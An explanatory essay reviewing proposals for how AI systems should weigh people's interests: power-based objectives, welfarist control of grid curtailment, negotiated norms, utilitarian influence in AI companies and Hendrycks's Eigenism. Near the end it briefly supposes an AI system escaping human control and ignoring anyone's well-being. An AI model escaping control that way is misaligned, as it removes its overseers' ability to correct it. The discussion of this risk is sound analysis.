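In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) keep the sum over people and time but replace utility with a measure of human power. They argue that people's goals change and that a machine can't reliably infer them, so their robot tries to keep people able to achieve a wide range of possible goals instead of trying to learn which ones they have.

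If Alice can reliably bring about any one of k outcomes, she has log₂ k bits of power, so two options give her 1 bit and four give her 2. Outcomes she can reach only some of the time count for less. The robot has to allow for her limited knowledge and her mistakes, so it also gains by explaining things to her. Because the robot assumes that people plan for the worst action it hasn't ruled out, it has a reason to make binding promises, such as labelling its buttons and doing what the labels say.

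Heitzig and Potham combine people's power using a formula that gives priority to those with little of it. In its simplest form, the formula divides one by each person's number of options, adds up the results, and puts a minus sign in front to get the score at one time. If Alice and Bob have two options each, the score is −(1/2 + 1/2) = −1. If Alice has one option and Bob has a million, the score is slightly below −1. So the robot won't take away Alice's last real choice, however much power this would give Bob.

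This protection weakens in larger groups. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have two options each, for a score of −1.5. If Alice drops to one option while Bob and Carol rise to five each, the score improves to −1.4. No single person's gain could offset Alice's loss, but two people's combined gains can. These results use ξ = 1, where ξ is a parameter that makes the formula stricter as it increases. At ξ = 10, the formula protects Alice against the combined gains of up to 1,023 others. Protecting everyone from everyone else requires a much higher value, and the score then depends almost entirely on the least powerful person.

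The robot applies another function to each period's score, discounts the results by its own γ and adds them up. Unlike in the double sum, the robot has to add over people before adding over time, because the function penalises periods in which people have little power, even if they have more later. The choice of γ is still open and raises the same problem of step length.

Measuring power instead of utility prevents anyone from dominating the sum with enormously intense preferences, because each goal's probability of success lies between 0 and 1. But counting options can give too much weight to trivial choices. A choice of four ice creams gives 2 bits, while a choice between leaving prison and staying gives 1. Heitzig and Potham can reply that leaving prison opens up many other options, which a good model would also count. Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as different goals.

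They also have the robot choose better actions more often without always choosing the top one, to limit the damage if the formula is wrong. They claim only that this may be safer than maximising utility, based on theory and simple model situations.

### Sharing a crowded power line

Engineers already build automatic systems that divide scarce things among people, such as water, road space and room on the power grid. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, want them to state openly how these systems trade one person's interests against another's. They start with a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes and three conditions:

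- If everyone is better off under one outcome, it ranks higher.
- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people fare under those two.
- Small errors in measuring people's costs don't overturn the ranking.

When there are at least three possible outcomes, it follows that the system can rank them by a single function of everyone's costs. Treating people alike is optional, since a hospital may deserve priority over a house. The second condition rules out scaling each person's utilities from their worst available option to their best. That scaling made the robot's choice between X and Y depend on chore Z.

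The conditions don't determine what the function is. Hall and colleagues illustrate this with homes whose solar panels produce more power than the grid can take. Suppose (again with made-up numbers) that Alice's panels can produce 10 kilowatts and Bob's 5. Bob lives at the far end of the line, so each of his kilowatts uses twice as much of the grid's capacity as one of Alice's, and Alice's output plus twice Bob's can't exceed 12.

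| Rule | Alice | Bob | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste as little power as possible | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Make the largest cut as small as possible | 7.3 | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| Maximise the sum of logarithms | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The first rule is an equal-weight sum, under which Bob loses most of his output because of where he lives. The third resembles a prioritarian sum. Each rule has some support in law or policy, since governments want more renewable energy, equal access to the grid and a fair return for people who invest in panels.

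Hall and colleagues also warn against using a measure of inequality as the whole objective. If two people's costs are 1 and 2 under one plan and 3 and 3 under another, the second plan scores better on the widely used Gini index, although it leaves both people worse off.

Automatic control has an advantage over a single decision because a system that cuts Bob's output today can measure the result and make it up to him tomorrow. Engineers must then decide whether the system should be fair each day or over a whole year. The paper offers this framework as a starting point. It is useful mostly because it requires engineers to write down a choice they now often make by following industry habit.

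### Norms instead of a sum

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, rather than maximise one person's preferences or the sum of everyone's. The people the system affects should negotiate those norms. In their view, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general assistant should help its user without pretending to know what the user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, and refuse to harm others.

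Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already relies less on personal preferences than its usual description suggests. Developers typically ask people whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally like it. Most users might enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but that doesn't mean it should. Developers could give copyright holders a veto instead of adding up their objections and everyone else's enjoyment in one total.

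Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make several arguments against adding up humanity's preferences. People may have no complete ranking of their own options, let alone one comparable with other people's. Finding the best plan for everyone would take an impossible amount of information and computing. No company or government has an incentive to build a machine that serves everyone impartially, and a single machine with that much power could end up enforcing its creators' values.

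A defender of the sum can accept much of this, because a standard for judging outcomes doesn't have to be a procedure for making decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also draw this distinction. A utilitarian might want assistants to follow simple norms because this leads to better results than having each one calculate what is best for humanity. The computing argument is also weaker against approximate sums. NICE, for example, compares treatments with a rough sum without knowing every patient's preferences.

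People may be unable to agree on norms, which is the harder problem for the norms-based approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that if a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. For other cases, they suggest norms that people would agree to under fair conditions, even if they haven't done so. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on one scale for ranking every outcome.

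This is convincing for a writing assistant but less so for the dam. The dam affects people who won't be born for a century. They can't negotiate, so the designers have to imagine what they would accept. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, so relying on hypothetical agreement raises the same dispute about how to combine people's interests. Norms can still rule out some plans, such as flooding a village without consulting anyone, but they don't determine how much cheap electricity would justify a given loss to people downstream.

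### Utilitarians in AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, objects to the people who might choose the sum. It argues that total utilitarians have too much influence in AI companies and could endanger humanity. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the undiscounted sum of everyone's well-being, with equal weight for all beings that can feel, which would include AI systems if they could feel.

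Suppose a unit of electricity produces 1 unit of well-being for a human and 1,000 for an AI system. With 10,000 units of electricity, the total is highest if the AI systems get everything. Philosophers call a being that gains so much more from resources than others do a "utility monster". Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed a compromise in which such beings get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. In the example, this lowers the total by only 999 out of 10 million. The essay replies that we may not be able to control the result so precisely, and that someone who cares only about the total might accept a risk of human extinction to maximize it.

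The essay's argument about the sum is sound if its assumptions hold, but its evidence about the companies is much weaker. It relies heavily on personal and professional ties to the effective altruism movement, which don't show what anyone would do. It also cites an estimate by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. The essay itself says that some utilitarians in the industry would shy away from the most extreme conclusions.

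Utilitarians and others replied in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. Some pointed out that effective altruists worry a lot about human extinction. A utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AI systems may feel nothing or may mostly suffer, and because an AI system that escapes human control might not care about anyone's well-being, including its own. One commenter objected that disliking a conclusion doesn't refute it, since slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied.

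The reply about uncertainty works only if the AI system's chance of great happiness is very small or if great suffering is about as likely. For example, if an AI system has a 1% chance of getting 1,000 units of well-being from the electricity and otherwise gets nothing, its expected gain is 10 units, compared with 1 for a human. The reply about loss of control is stronger, because it gives even a committed utilitarian a reason not to hand over power soon.

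The essay instead recommends Eigenism, a theory by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whom the thread also names as the essay's author. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) also proposes a weighted sum of well-being, but each agent weights others by how much of its identity they share, such as memories, relationships and character. An egoist gives everyone else a weight of 0, a utilitarian gives everyone a weight of 1, and Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between. Each agent's weights form one row of the matrix w_ij. Hendrycks adds no discount factor because the weights already fall as the links between an agent and the world fade over time.

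Hendrycks divides the credit for each piece of information among everyone who carries it, so that common traits don't count too much. Under this rule, almost nothing is lost if a system makes 1,000 identical copies of itself and deletes 999, which seems plausible. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog objects, in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, that the same rule applies to suffering. If one copy of Bob suffers at −100, a million identical copies suffering equally each get a millionth of the weight, so the total is still −100. The blogger also calculates from Hendrycks's own estimates that a person should care about themselves 360 billion times as much as about a foreign stranger. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative, but the gap would have to be much smaller for the theory to match the common sense it is meant to capture.

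These weights raise a further problem if an AI system uses them, because they depend on the system's own connections. People who had never used the system would get very little weight, as would most people not yet born. Hendrycks sees the dependence on connections as an advantage, because a system that shares a long history with particular people would have a selfish reason to protect them.
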